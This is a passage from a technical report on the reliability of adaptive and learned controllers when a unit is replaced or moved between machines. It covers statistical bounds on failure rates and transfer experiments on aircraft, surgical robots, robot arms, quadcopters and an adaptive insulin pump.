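A clean record therefore limits the sum of the rates to 3/*t* and their average to 3/*Nt*. But one unit might account for the whole sum, so the limit for the worst unit is 3/*t*, the same as its own hours would have given. The other 999 records don't lower this limit unless there are separate grounds for thinking that the units are alike.

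The average may be all a regulator needs to limit the number of accidents across a fleet. It also describes the risk of taking a unit at random and using it for an hour. But an owner who keeps the unit for a year has a one in a thousand chance of having the bad one, which has a 95% chance of failing in that time. Spares may not be a random selection. Many reach the stores because someone removed them from a machine, perhaps after complaints about its behavior, so the stores could contain a higher proportion of bad units than the fleet.

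Failures can show how much the units vary, if operators record serial numbers, but a failure-free year gives no indication of this. If 1,000 units were equally reliable and three failures occurred, the chance that all three came from the same unit would be about one in a million. An operator who saw this happen would have good reason to stop pooling data from the units.

A fleet's hours may all come from controllers on the machines where they learned, which leaves exchanged units untested. In the earlier gain example, a unit with a gain of 2 worked perfectly on a plant with *b* = 0.5 but was unstable on one with *b* = 1.2. A fleet of such units could run for 3 million hours without a failure, with none of those hours on an exchanged unit. The limit of one in a million would then apply only to the existing pairs of controller and machine, and a replacement creates a new pair. Littlewood and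 Strigini make a similar point about ordinary software, whose reliability can differ greatly between sites. They knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

### Testing a sample of units

Suppose an operator picks units at random, moves each to a randomly chosen machine and records whether it passes a test. If a fraction *p* of all such pairings would pass, the chance that all *n* tested pairings pass is *pⁿ*. For *p* = 0.95 and *n* = 59, this is 4.8%. So if 59 out of 59 pass, the operator can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of all pairings would pass.

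Stronger claims need larger samples. To support a pass rate of 99%, the operator needs 299 passes without a failure, and to support 99.9%, 2,995. To allow for one failure and still claim 95%, the operator needs a sample of 93.

After 59 passes, the next pairing could still be among the 5% that fail. Littlewood and Strigini give the chance of another success after *n* successes in *n* trials as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), for someone who began with no opinion about the success rate. They applied this to software development methods that had always succeeded, but the arithmetic is the same for units. Here the chance of success is 60/61, which leaves a 1.6% chance of failure. That might be acceptable for a warehouse robot but not for a flight controller.

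Littlewood and Strigini distinguish two errors in forecasts of this kind. The sample may be unrepresentative by chance, which the confidence level accounts for, or the new case may come from a different population, which no confidence level covers. If the operator tests 59 units on one machine, the sample includes many units but only one installation. If all 59 come from short-haul aircraft, the sample provides little evidence about a unit on a long-haul aircraft. The population also changes as the units keep learning, so a sample taken in January describes only what the units had learned by then.

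### Replacing a system with one thought to be better

Sometimes the owner has reason to think a replacement is at least as good as the old unit. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculated how much this belief supports confidence in the replacement's reliability. In their main case, engineers replace a protection system, such as one that shuts down a nuclear reactor, with a newer one built to the same requirements. They measure reliability as the probability of failure on demand.

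In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only beliefs they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the new system is no worse than the old one. The method then uses whichever probability distribution consistent with those beliefs gives the worst result.

Suppose the assessor knows that the old system fails once in 1,000 demands and is certain that the new one is no worse. The new system's worst-case expected failure probability is then also one in 1,000, since the two could be equal. If the assessor is only 90% confident that the new system is no worse, that figure rises to about one in 10, because the worst case assigns the remaining 10% probability to a system that fails every time.

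Testing soon rules out such extremes. In one example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Ten failure-free demands reduce the new system's worst-case probability of failure per demand from 11% to 0.5%, and 1,000 reduce it to 0.104%. Further testing cannot bring it below 0.1%, because the assessor has not claimed that the old system was better than that.

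To get a lower worst-case failure probability, the assessor needs a stronger belief about the old system, for example that it may have no faults. If the assessor gives this a 50% chance, 10,000 failure-free demands bring the worst case down to about 4 in 100,000. Such a belief can be reasonable for simple conventional software but is much harder to defend for machine learning. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues think it unlikely that even a "possibly perfect" model exists for any real application, because failures are too easy to find.

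The assessor could also supply a full probability distribution for the old system's failure probability. In another example, this distribution has an average of about 1 in 1,000, and the new system handles 100,000 demands without failing. The worst-case figure is then 11.4 in 100,000 if the assessor is 90% confident that the new system is no worse than the old one, and 2.63 in 100,000 if the assessor is certain of it.

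Littlewood and colleagues compare this with the ordinary calculation behind the 59 passes, which ignores the old system. At 99% confidence, the ordinary calculation requires about 40,000 demands for the first of these figures and 175,000 for the second. The comparison is rough, since the conservative method gives an expected value and the ordinary one a confidence limit. Still, the belief reduced the testing needed only when the assessor was certain. With 10% doubt, the conservative method required more than twice as many demands as the ordinary calculation.

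Littlewood and colleagues warn that using the old system's distribution as the starting point for the new one is optimistic, even when the new system is certainly no worse. A system that improves on a very bad predecessor may still be bad enough to matter, yet good enough to pass the tests. In the same example, this method would give about 0.9 in 100,000, a third of the worst-case figure for a new system that is certainly no worse.

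For learning controllers, the belief is often doubtful. A blank replacement probably starts out worse than the adapted unit it replaces, and one that learned elsewhere might be better or worse. Littlewood and colleagues also point out that a component can be more reliable by its own specification and still make the system less reliable, if the specification wrongly describes what the system needs.

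The same mathematics applies when a system stays the same but its environment changes, as Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) show in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*. IEC 61508 accepts past service as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako and colleagues consider this rule too strict because small changes seldom ruin reliability, but it is hard to say how much the old evidence is still worth.

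One example is a self-driving car that moves from City A to City B. The company is 90% confident that the chance of a fatal accident is no more than one in 10 billion per mile, and wants 95% confidence that it is no more than one in 100 million in City B. If only driving in City B counts as evidence, the company needs 75.5 million miles without a fatality, compared with 300 million under the 3/*T* rule. It needs fewer miles because of its prior belief, which means the odds only have to rise from 9:1 to 19:1.

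Miles driven in City A can reduce this requirement, in some cases to zero, if the company has good reason to think that City B is no more dangerous. But beyond a certain point, around half a billion miles in several of the examples, more clean miles in City A weaken the case that the car is safe in City B. The company's stated beliefs do not exclude a car that is extremely safe in A and unsafe in B, and a very long clean record in A makes that combination relatively more likely. This result comes from worst-case reasoning, but the unit with a gain of 2 fits the same description, because the tuning that suited its old plant made it unstable on the stronger one.

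### Guarantees for new environments

Another way to allow for differences between installations is to train a controller on many of them and calculate how well it should do on the next. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, give a method for doing this with robots. Training produces a set of probabilities for choosing among possible controllers. With a chance of at least 1 − δ, the average failure rate in new environments is no more than

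*C* + √[(*D* + ln(2√*N*/δ)) / 2*N*]

Here *N* is the number of training environments and *C* is the average failure rate in them. *D* measures how far training moved the probabilities from the values the engineers set before seeing any data. The bound therefore penalises a controller that fits its training environments too closely.

In one experiment, a simulated vehicle had to steer through a field of 20 to 40 cylinders. Majumdar and colleagues used 1,000 random fields to guarantee, with 99% confidence, that the vehicle would avoid a collision at least 87.9% of the time on average. In 100,000 new fields, it avoided a collision about 91% of the time. They also tested the method on a small drone, which had a guarantee of 88.6% and completed 18 of 20 real flights.

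The definition of an environment is broad enough to include wind or an object that a robot has to grasp, so an engineer could treat each plant in a fleet as an environment. But a guarantee of 87.9% success would allow the controller to fail every time on 12.1% of the plants. The guarantee also averages over the controllers that the method might choose, so a unit with one particular controller could do worse. Guaranteeing at most one failure in a million would take more than 13 million training environments, even if the controller never failed in any of them.

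The new plant must also come from the same population as the training plants. Majumdar and colleagues can relax this requirement if there is a known limit on how much the new population might differ. In an experiment where the new obstacles tended to be larger, 5,000 training fields gave a guarantee of 80.3% for any change up to a stated size. The method could cover a learning controller that starts blank, because it allows a controller's commands to depend on past sensor readings. If the controller had already learned elsewhere, its commands would also depend on a history that the training runs did not include.

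A guarantee for each individual case would be better. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) examines whether this is possible without assumptions about how the data are distributed. In its example, a doctor predicts how much a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. The doctor's predicted ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they were right for more than 95% of the others.

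An existing method, split conformal prediction, provides the overall guarantee. To apply it to controller exchanges, an engineer would first fit a formula that predicts the peak error on the new machine from the unit's gain and the plant's strength. The engineer would then compare the formula's predictions with the results of 99 further exchanges, rank the misses by size and use the 95th smallest as a margin on either side of each new prediction. The resulting range would contain the true peak error in at least 95% of exchanges on average, even if the formula was poor. However, the range could still be wrong every time for units with an unusual gain.

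Earlier statisticians had proved that, without assumptions, any method that guarantees 95% for every value of a continuous quantity such as the gain must give ranges of infinite average length. Barber and colleagues weakened the requirement so that the guarantee must hold only for each group that makes up at least a tenth of the cases. A method can achieve this by aiming for 99.5% overall, which makes the ranges much wider, and they proved that no method can do essentially better. If the group were a single unit in a fleet of 1,000, the overall figure would have to be 99.995%, and split conformal prediction would need at least 19,999 exchanges to give a finite range.

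The problem can be easier if we assume that similar units behave similarly. An engineer can then use results from units with nearby gains, and Barber and colleagues describe a method that guarantees coverage over groups of similar cases. The assumption is least safe near a stability limit, where two units with almost the same gain can behave very differently. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) confirms that the basic limits still hold and that researchers are now looking for relaxed guarantees.

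The proof does not rule out guarantees for values that occur repeatedly, such as a serial number. An engineer can collect repeated results from one identified unit and make a claim about that unit.

### What a claim about one unit costs

Testing the unit avoids assumptions about the rest of the fleet, but the 3/*T* rule then applies only to that unit's hours. A one-hour installation test without a failure gives an upper limit of three failures per hour, which is too high to be useful. To bring the limit down to one failure per thousand hours, the unit would have to run for 3,000 hours without a failure, or about four months of continuous running.

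Those hours count in full only while the unit stays unchanged. Butler and Finelli note that if the chance of failure changes over time, the tester has to estimate it separately for each period of interest, which takes even more testing. If learning changes a unit substantially every 100 hours, its current state never has more than 100 hours of evidence, and the limit never falls below 3 in 100 per hour. Successive hours are also not independent tests, because the unit's behavior in each hour depends on what it learned before. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how an assessor can include doubts about independence in a conservative calculation.

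Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar problem with software repairs. A bad fix can do unlimited harm, and the only way they see to regain confidence is to run the program for a long time without a failure caused by the fix. A learning controller makes such changes continually, and no programmer reviews them. Even if engineers were 99% confident that each update left the unit no worse, and the updates were independent, they could be only 37% confident that none of 100 updates had made it worse.

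Testing frozen copies of the learned state in simulators is much faster, and pooling their hours is valid because the copies are identical. A thousand simulators running at ten times real speed would produce 3 million hours in 12.5 days, but they would need 34 years to produce enough for the one-in-a-billion target.

Limits on behaviour can make fleet evidence useful again. If engineers can prove that every permitted learned state is safe across the fleet, as with the capped gain, the remaining failures come mostly from hardware and code that all the units share. Pooled hours are good evidence about those failures, and engineers need to check only the plant on each unit.

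A run-time monitor that does not learn can have a similar effect. Suppose 3,000 hours of testing show that one unit needs its monitor at most once in a thousand hours. If the monitor and its fallback fail at most once in a million demands, the combined rate is at most one failure in a billion hours. Showing that the monitor and fallback are this reliable takes 3 million failure-free test demands, but testers can divide these among all the monitors in the fleet. With 95% confidence in each figure, we can be at least 90% confident in both.

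One failure in a million demands is a lot to require of a monitor. Littlewood and Strigini report that guidelines for the British nuclear industry did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. If the monitor failed that often, the unit itself could need the monitor to step in no more than once in 100,000 hours. Showing this for one unit would take 300,000 hours of operation, or 34 years.

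The calculation also requires the monitor to be just as reliable in the situations this unit creates. Butler and Finelli warn against assuming that separate safeguards fail independently. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. A badly matched controller might push a machine towards its limits faster than any unit in the monitor's tests. The 3 million test demands would therefore have to include the worst learned states a replacement could bring, on the plants where those states would do the most harm.

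## Experiments: learned controllers moved between machines

A fleet's clean record comes mostly from controllers running on the machines where they learned. Finding out what happens when a controller runs on a different machine requires moving it and measuring the result. Roboticists have often done this with frozen controllers on surgical instruments, robot arms and small drones. Engineers have also flown learning controllers on full-size aircraft, but without moving them between aircraft.

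### Learning controllers in flight

Engineers first tested self-adjusting flight controllers on the X-15 research aircraft in the 1960s, according to *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024). An X-15 later crashed, killing its pilot. Rushby, in *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, blames adaptive control for the accident but does not explain what the controller did wrong. He also objects that an adaptive system's two components, the ordinary controller and the learning mechanism, share one task and can interfere with each other.

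NASA's NF-15B, a heavily modified F-15 fighter, combined a conventional controller with a neural network. The conventional controller compared the aircraft's response with a model of the desired response and corrected the difference. The network added a further correction when large errors remained. For pitch, the network was only a weighted sum of seven inputs, and learning changed the weights. It learned only from errors at least 20% larger than those engineers had seen in simulated manoeuvres without a failure.

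Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* describes a test in which the aircraft suddenly became less stable. The NF-15B has canards, small surfaces ahead of the wing, that move with the angle of attack. NASA changed the multiplier that sets this movement from its normal value of 1 to a negative value. More negative values made the aircraft less stable in pitch.

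The failure lowered the effective gain, so the relevant gain margin is how much further the gain could fall before the aircraft became unstable. The phase margin is how much extra lag, in degrees of a cycle, the system could tolerate. The table converts Bosworth's gain margins from decibels to percentages.

| Canard multiplier | Tolerable fall in gain, network off | Network on | Phase margin, network off | Network on |
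|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 46% | 52% | 47° | 47° |
| −1.0 | 30% | 53% | 41° | 47° |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% | 28° | 41° |
| −1.5 | 18% | 44% | 17° | 46° |

The network restored most of the margin lost in the worst failure but made little difference in the mildest. Bosworth calculated these margins with the weights frozen at their average during the test manoeuvre, a choice he calls somewhat arbitrary. If a unit were still learning, an examiner measuring a frozen copy of its learned state would also have to choose which values to freeze.

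The weights did not settle, especially after the larger failures. When the pilot repeated one manoeuvre at a multiplier of −1.5, the weights kept changing and one reached its limit. The aircraft then followed the desired response more closely, but the higher gain left less margin against high-frequency oscillation. A spare loaded with the weights from before the repeat would therefore have behaved differently from one loaded with those from after it.

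Part of the problem was that the conventional controller and the network could both remove a steady error, which is the kind of shared work Rushby warns about. The network took over slowly, and in the meantime the accumulated error stayed large enough to keep changing one of the weights.

Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009) ran the network on a single computer with no backup, so they worried most about a false command that would drive a control surface rapidly to one side and hold it there. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* reports that they first relied on a monitor that switched the network off when the aircraft exceeded set limits. When they tested such a false command in pitch, the monitor switched the network off at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g.

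They then added a "floating limiter", which puts a moving window around the network's command. The command can change quickly inside the window, but the window drifts slowly. If the command pushes against one edge, the limiter slows it and stops the learning. If this lasts a tenth of a second in pitch, or a quarter of a second in roll or yaw, the conventional controller takes over. The limiter kept the peak to about 2.3 g in the same test.

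This limiter would be hard to move to another aircraft. Larson and colleagues tuned the drift rates in a simulator of the NF-15B, with separate values for each type and size of failure. They knew which values to use because they chose the failures, but a technician fitting a spare to a worn aircraft would not know. The limiter was also too strict in a few simulated cases and switched the network off almost immediately.

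Another flight test simulated a jam by locking the left stabilator, one of the two moving tail surfaces, 7.5 seconds into a manoeuvre at Mach 0.75. Larson and colleagues later fed the pilot's recorded inputs into the simulator, and the simulated aircraft responded almost exactly as the real one had. This supports testing learned states in simulation, at least for an aircraft modelled this well. Larson and colleagues give no stability margins for the jammed stabilator, so the margins in the table apply only to the canard failure.

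All these tests used one aircraft, so they provide no direct evidence about exchanging controllers. A sudden failure resembles an exchange in that the controller has to control a plant it has not adapted to. But the sensors, actuators and computers stayed the same, and a replacement could change any of them.

### Starting blank on an aircraft

The flight test closest to fitting a blank learning controller used a Cessna Citation II, a small passenger jet. Konatala and colleagues flew a controller that started without a model of the aircraft and learned to follow commanded rates of pitch or roll. One version moved the elevator in a set pattern for 20 seconds to estimate how the aircraft responded, then trained for 40 seconds and stopped learning. Another version kept learning for the rest of the flight after the first 20 seconds.

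Between November 2022 and December 2023, 29 of 36 trials met the design specification. Four of the first eight failed, compared with three of the remaining 28. In two of the early failures the estimated model was inverted, and in one of these the controller's commands were inverted too. An inverted model is like a negative learned value for *b* in the earlier gain example, which would make every correction push the wrong way. In two other trials the aircraft departed from level flight around the time the controller was learning its model.

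A blank replacement, with no learned state, could have the same difficulties. For the first 20 seconds, this one moved the controls without correcting the aircraft's response, which would be unacceptable just after take-off. Engineers had also tuned its learning settings on a detailed model of the Citation, and those settings might be wrong for another type of aircraft.

Konatala and colleagues also tested the controller with the landing gear lowered or the flaps extended. It handled the lowered gear and flaps at 15°, but oscillated slightly with flaps at 40°. The parameters it learned differed between configurations much more clearly than its tracking errors did, so, as with the two accelerometers earlier, similar performance did not mean similar learned parameters.

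The controller performed less well when the aircraft changed during a trial. Extending the flaps to 15° and retracting them caused no trouble, but both trials in which the flaps went on to 40° and back failed. These changes took seconds or minutes, whereas wear develops over years, so the failures are better evidence about a sudden exchange than about gradual ageing.

### Frozen controllers on machines of the same type

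A da Vinci surgical robot moves its instruments with cables, which stretch and wear, so the motors' sensors do not show exactly where the tip is. Surgeons often change instruments during an operation, and the cables differ slightly from one instrument to the next. Paradis, Hwang and colleagues tested how well learned control worked after such a change in *Intermittent Visual Servoing* (2020), using three instruments of the same type on a research version of the robot.

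The robot had to pick up small blocks and place them on pegs. One control method used a calibration, a neural network that had learned to predict a particular instrument's true position from earlier commands. Paradis and colleagues trained a calibration for each of three instruments and tested each one on all three. They also trained a policy, a learned rule for choosing movements, with instrument A only. The policy used a camera to correct the position of the instrument's tip. The table gives the percentage of blocks moved successfully, in about 120 attempts for most entries.

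| Instrument fitted | No calibration | Calibrated on A | Calibrated on B | Calibrated on C | Camera policy from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72.6 | 97.5 | 48.1 | 55.2 | 99.2 |
| B | 31.3 | 58.5 | 98.3 | 67.0 | 99.2 |
| C | 47.2 | 27.8 | 81.6 | 97.4 | 100.0 |

Every calibration worked well on its own instrument and worse on the other two. In three of the six exchanges, the robot did worse with another instrument's calibration than with none. Averages can hide this: with the calibration from B, the robot succeeded 77% of the time across all three instruments, compared with 51% without calibration, but on A it did clearly worse with B's calibration than with none.

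In these experiments, the researchers kept the frozen controller and changed the plant to another of the same type. The results are also relevant to a learning controller that arrives with a state learned elsewhere. A calibration fitted to one instrument is much like a learned state, so the table suggests how such a controller might perform before it adapts.

The camera policy kept working after the exchanges because it measured the result of each movement. It made ten small corrections a second, and each only had to reduce the error. On the unfamiliar instruments it needed about 0.75 seconds of correction to pick up a block, compared with 0.6 seconds on A. This works when the robot can pause above a peg, but there may not be enough time for such corrections in an unstable aircraft.

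Two robot arms of the same model can differ enough that a policy trained on one usually fails on the other. In *SPACE*, Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2026) used two Franka Research 3 arms, one built in 2022 and the other in 2024, with the same control software and the same inertia and gravity settings. They trained a policy on one arm to lift a box onto a desk. It succeeded in 98% of attempts on that arm and 18% on the other.

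The two arms moved different distances in response to the same command. When Lee and colleagues replayed one recorded series of commands 50 times, the average position error was 6.3 mm on the original arm and 32.6 mm on the other. They attribute the difference to wear, manufacturing differences and set-up details such as cable tension, none of which would appear in a part number or a checksum. The experiment used only two arms, so it cannot show whether such a large drop in performance is common.

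*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports much better results with a policy trained on many robots. Up to 96 robots pooled their experience, which a central system used to update a shared policy before sending the new version back to them. The final policies succeeded in 93.3% to 99.2% of trials on five tasks, such as packaging phones. Each success rate comes from 120 trials, 60 on each of two robots that had contributed no training data.

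The contrast with the Franka arms suggests that variety in training helps, but the comparison is not controlled because the robots and tasks were different. Two robots are also a small sample, however many trials each one performs. A pooled score of 93.3% could mean that one robot never failed and the other failed in 13% of its trials.

Central learning also suits configuration control, because each update is a new version of a frozen controller. But in this experiment, robots could run different versions while training continued. The operator of a regulated fleet would have to prevent or record this.

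### Frozen controllers on a different type of machine

In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to race two quadcopters, one with 3-inch propellers and the other with 5-inch propellers. The smaller quadcopter had about half the thrust-to-weight ratio of the larger and responded less than half as strongly in pitch. In simulation, networks trained for one quadcopter crashed in 99.8% to 100% of runs on the other, compared with at most 2% on the one they were trained for.

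A learned controller can remain usable when moved between robot arms but perform clearly worse. In *Sustainable Transfer Learning for Adaptive Robot Skills* (2026), a policy trained on a simulated UR5e arm succeeded every time on that arm, in an average of 126 time steps. On a simulated Panda arm, it succeeded 78.79% of the time and averaged 170 steps. A policy trained on the Panda from the start succeeded 97.98% of the time in 117 steps. A test that counted only completed tasks would miss the transferred policy's slowdown.

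Changing a robot's gripper can reduce a learned controller's success more than changing its arm. In *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints*, Hwang, Seo and Won (2026) tested five published policies that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They ran all the tests in simulation, with 120 attempts per set-up. On the original Panda arm and gripper, the policies succeeded 96 to 116 times. On a UR5e arm with the original gripper, four policies succeeded 88 to 106 times and the fifth succeeded 37 times. On the Panda arm with any of three industrial grippers, no policy succeeded more than 30 times.

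Each gripper could lift the test object in a programmed grasp, so all three would have passed an installation test that checked only the gripper. The problem was in the policies, which had learned to work with the original gripper, partly by relying on its appearance.

To separate the effects of appearance and mechanics, Hwang and colleagues made the original gripper look like a new one without changing how it moved. Two of the policies then succeeded in 0 and 2 of 100 attempts. With the new mechanics and the old appearance, they succeeded 43 and 35 times. Two other policies did worse with the new mechanics than with the new appearance. A replacement part's appearance can therefore affect how well a camera-based controller works, and the size of the effect depends on the controller.

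A check before installation might catch some of these problems. Hwang and colleagues compared how each policy's image-processing network represented pictures of the old and new set-ups. The size of the difference helped rank the visual risks without running the robot, but it missed failures caused by the gripper's mechanics, so an installer would still need to test the complete task.

Small differences in testing can also be mistaken for differences between machines. Hwang and colleagues raised one policy's success rate from 68% to 88% with the same robot by matching the original random-number procedure and simulator version. Comparing success rates from separate experiments is therefore unreliable unless the gap is large.

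### Training on varied machines

One remedy is to train the controller on such a wide range of machines that the new one probably falls within it. Ferede and colleagues trained a general network on simulated quadcopters whose properties varied widely enough to include both of their real craft. In simulation, the network crashed in 5.4% of runs on the smaller craft and 1.2% on the larger. It then flew both real quadcopters.

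The general network was slower than the specialised ones. In 12 seconds, the real 3-inch craft passed 31 gates with the general network and up to 39 with a specialised one. The 5-inch craft passed 46 with the general network and up to 49 with a specialised one. Each network flew only three times on each craft, which is too few flights to establish a crash rate.

Even a network that would only ever fly one quadcopter needed some variation in training. Networks trained on the exact estimated properties of one quadcopter passed 46 to 60 gates in simulation, but only 5 to 13 on the real craft. The same could happen to a frozen controller if a manufacturer trained it on a perfect model of a new machine and an owner then installed it in an old one.

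In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained separate controllers for 1,000 simulated quadrotors and then trained one small network to imitate them all. The network flew ten real quadrotors weighing from 32 g to 2.4 kg. On a figure of eight repeated every 5.5 seconds, their average tracking errors ranged from 17 to 29 cm. The error on one of them, a Crazyflie, was 19 cm, compared with 17 cm for a controller trained specifically for it.

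This network's 2,084 parameters never change in service, so it is a frozen controller. But it has a short-term memory, which lets it estimate within milliseconds how the craft responds. Eschmann and colleagues estimated a simulated craft's thrust-to-weight ratio quite accurately from the contents of this memory. An installer might use such an estimate to check whether a machine is within the range covered in training.

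The memory resets whenever the controller starts, so every copy begins in the same state. An owner gets much of the benefit of a learning controller without having a learned state to erase or transfer. The network kept control even when Eschmann and colleagues replaced up to three of a craft's two-blade propellers with three-blade ones, although it had trained only on craft with matching propellers.

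In another simulator, the controller flew a craft with more than twice the highest thrust-to-weight ratio in its training, but made large errors in altitude. Some real craft also bobbed up and down, probably because their velocity readings arrived late. Eschmann and colleagues reproduced this in simulation with delays of 10 to 30 milliseconds. An accurate but slightly slower replacement sensor could therefore cause the same problem.

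Results were more uneven on humanoid robots. In *Learning to Get Up Across Morphologies* (2025), a shared policy for standing up after a fall had an average success rate above 80% on four of seven robot models and above 58% on all seven. One model could get up with the shared policy but not with a policy trained specifically for that model. Training on varied machines can therefore give a controller an ability that training on one machine does not, but an owner still needs the result for their own model.

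### Adapting and calibrating after installation

Lee and colleagues instead corrected their policy for each arm. They trained it to choose the movement the arm should make, leaving a separate adapter to choose the command that would produce it. The adapter uses a linear formula:

command = *W* × desired movement + *b*

Here *b* is an offset, whereas in the earlier examples it was the actuator strength. If an arm completes only 80% of each commanded movement, *W* has to be 1.25, the value the controller on machine B learned in the toy example.

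The arm first makes random movements for about a minute to find initial values for *W* and *b*. The adapter then updates both after every step of the task. With this method, the policy succeeded in 84% of attempts on the second Franka arm, up from 18%. This result reflects both the initial calibration and the later adaptation, so it does not show how much each contributed.

Another test gives better evidence about adaptation. Lee and colleagues increased the weight of the box from 90 g to 530 g, a change the arm could detect only after picking it up. The original policy then failed every time, while the policy with the adapter succeeded in 92% of attempts. The offset for upward movement rose after the arm grasped the heavier box, as expected if the adapter was compensating for the weight.

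Hwang and colleagues tested calibration without further learning. They rotated the base of the simulated arm by 15°, so that it moved in the wrong direction when a policy commanded a movement relative to its current position. To correct this, the robot makes six small test movements, two along each axis. A matrix *M* describes how it responds, and *M*₀ describes how the original robot responded to the same commands. The software then multiplies each movement command by

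*C* = *M*⁻¹*M*₀

so that the new robot moves as the old one did. For example, if the new robot moves half as far for the same command, *C* doubles it.

On the rotated base, four policies succeeded in 18 to 74 of 120 attempts without this correction and in 87 to 114 with it. The rotation barely affected the fifth policy, which gave absolute positions. Hwang and colleagues also found that letting the policies check the camera more often could compensate for a weaker response, but not for the rotation. Feedback can make up for movements that are too short more easily than for movements in the wrong direction.

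No comparable fix worked for the grippers. For the four policies that use a camera on the robot's wrist, Hwang and colleagues tried moving the camera 6 cm or pasting a stored image of the old gripper over the new one. With one of the new grippers, neither change produced more than 34 successes in 120 attempts. Calibration can correct a simple difference in movement, but a gripper with a different shape changes what the robot sees and how it touches objects.

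The next table compares the remedies where there is a result for the same change with and without one.

| Change of machine | Remedy | Success without it | Success with it | Time needed on the new machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other quadcopter, simulated | Varied training | 0% to 0.2% of runs without a crash | 94.6% and 98.8% | None |
| Another surgical instrument | Calibration for that instrument | 31% to 73% | 97% to 98% | Many long test movements |
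| Rotated robot base, simulated | Calibration | 15% to 62% | 73% to 95% | Six short movements |
| Second Franka arm | Calibration and adaptation | 18% | 84% | About a minute |
| Heavier box | Adaptation, after calibration | 0% | 92% | Part of one lift |

Varied training is the easiest remedy for an installer because the spare needs no preparation. It also leaves the parameters fixed, which keeps configuration control simple. But the manufacturer has to anticipate the range of machines, and the controller may perform slightly worse on each.

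Calibration suits differences between machines that a few safe movements can reveal. It has to be repeated when the machine changes. Paradis and colleagues point out that long calibrations add to the wear on surgical instruments, which are approved for only ten operations. A calibration should be used only with the controller and machine it describes. If a workshop left instrument A's calibration in a robot fitted with instrument C, the robot would do worse than with no calibration.

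Adaptation is the only one of the three that can handle a change after installation, such as the heavier box, but also the only one that leaves behind a state nobody has tested. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by resetting the adapter to its calibrated values before every attempt. An owner could do the same at each start-up if the machine could tolerate briefly poorer control.

### Exchanging learned states

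None of these experiments swapped two learning controllers after each had adapted to a different machine, so the replacement case with the least predictable starting behaviour remains almost untested. The surgical calibrations come closest, but they did not keep learning after the exchange.

Researchers could extend the surgical experiment to fill this gap. With ten learning controllers and ten machines, they could let each controller adapt to its own machine and then try it on the other nine. The resulting 90 exchanges would not be independent tests, because each controller and machine would appear repeatedly. Researchers could copy each controller's learned state so that it starts every exchange from the same point.

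The controllers would need to run for longer before being moved. The quadcopter races lasted 12 seconds, and the NF-15B's weights were still changing when its tests ended. Neither experiment shows what a controller would contain after a year, especially if it had spent much of that year on a quiet machine with little to learn from.

Researchers should report the largest error and the recovery time for each exchange, and identify the worst pairing of controller and machine. A success rate is not enough, because a robot arm that swings wide and then completes its task counts as a success. A similar deviation on an aircraft or near a person could cause an accident.

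Researchers could also fit each machine with a reset controller, to find out whether erasing learned states is the safer default. Robot laboratories could run this experiment now. Aviation would have to start with experimental equipment because, according to Konatala and colleagues, the FAA had not certified any adaptive flight control system for use in national airspace as of 2024.

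## Systems in use: insulin dosing and driver assistance

Laboratories have barely tested replacing adapted controllers, but some people already depend on controllers that adapt to a particular body or car, and they replace these controllers when they break. Some people with type 1 diabetes wear insulin pumps that adjust to their bodies. Some car owners install a driver-assistance computer that was not part of the approved car and whose software estimates how that car responds to steering.

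### How an iLet adapts to its user

The iLet is an insulin pump from the American company Beta Bionics. It contains a controller and a pump from the FDA classes described earlier, and it takes readings from another company's glucose sensor. Every five minutes it calculates how much insulin to deliver. According to Beta Bionics' *iLet Bionic Pancreas System* (2024), a guide for clinicians, the iLet's algorithms need only the user's body weight to start. Other automated pumps need some information about the user's insulin doses, but the iLet doesn't accept any. The user can only choose among three glucose targets.

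Three algorithms share the work:

- The basal algorithm supplies the background insulin that the body needs all day. It stores a baseline dose for each of the 288 five-minute steps in 24 hours, and adjusts each dose to the current glucose level and trend.
- The correction algorithm adds insulin when glucose is well above the target or rising fast. It learns how aggressively to do this.
- The meal algorithm responds when the user announces breakfast, lunch or dinner and describes the meal as usual, smaller or larger. It learns a dose for each type of meal from the insulin that the user needed in the four hours after earlier ones, and gives about 75% of the expected need at once.

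Most of the learned state therefore consists of 288 baseline doses, a level of aggressiveness and three meal doses. These values are far easier to inspect than the weights of a neural network.

Beta Bionics also caps the doses. The basal and correction algorithms together can give at most 3 units in response to a sensor reading, and a meal dose can't exceed 24 units. The cap on basal insulin depends on weight and is 2.7 units an hour for a 60 kg person. Adaptation can't override the weight-based caps, so someone who enters far too low a weight may keep receiving too little insulin.

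The iLet can learn from misleading data, and Beta Bionics guards against one cause of this, which is that the tube carrying insulin into the body sometimes fails. The user may then not receive a dose that the iLet has recorded, so the meal algorithm does not learn from any meal that begins or ends with glucose more than 80 mg/dl above the target. But users can still distort what it learns by announcing large meals to get more insulin. They will get less next time, because the algorithm calculates that the last dose was more than the meal required.

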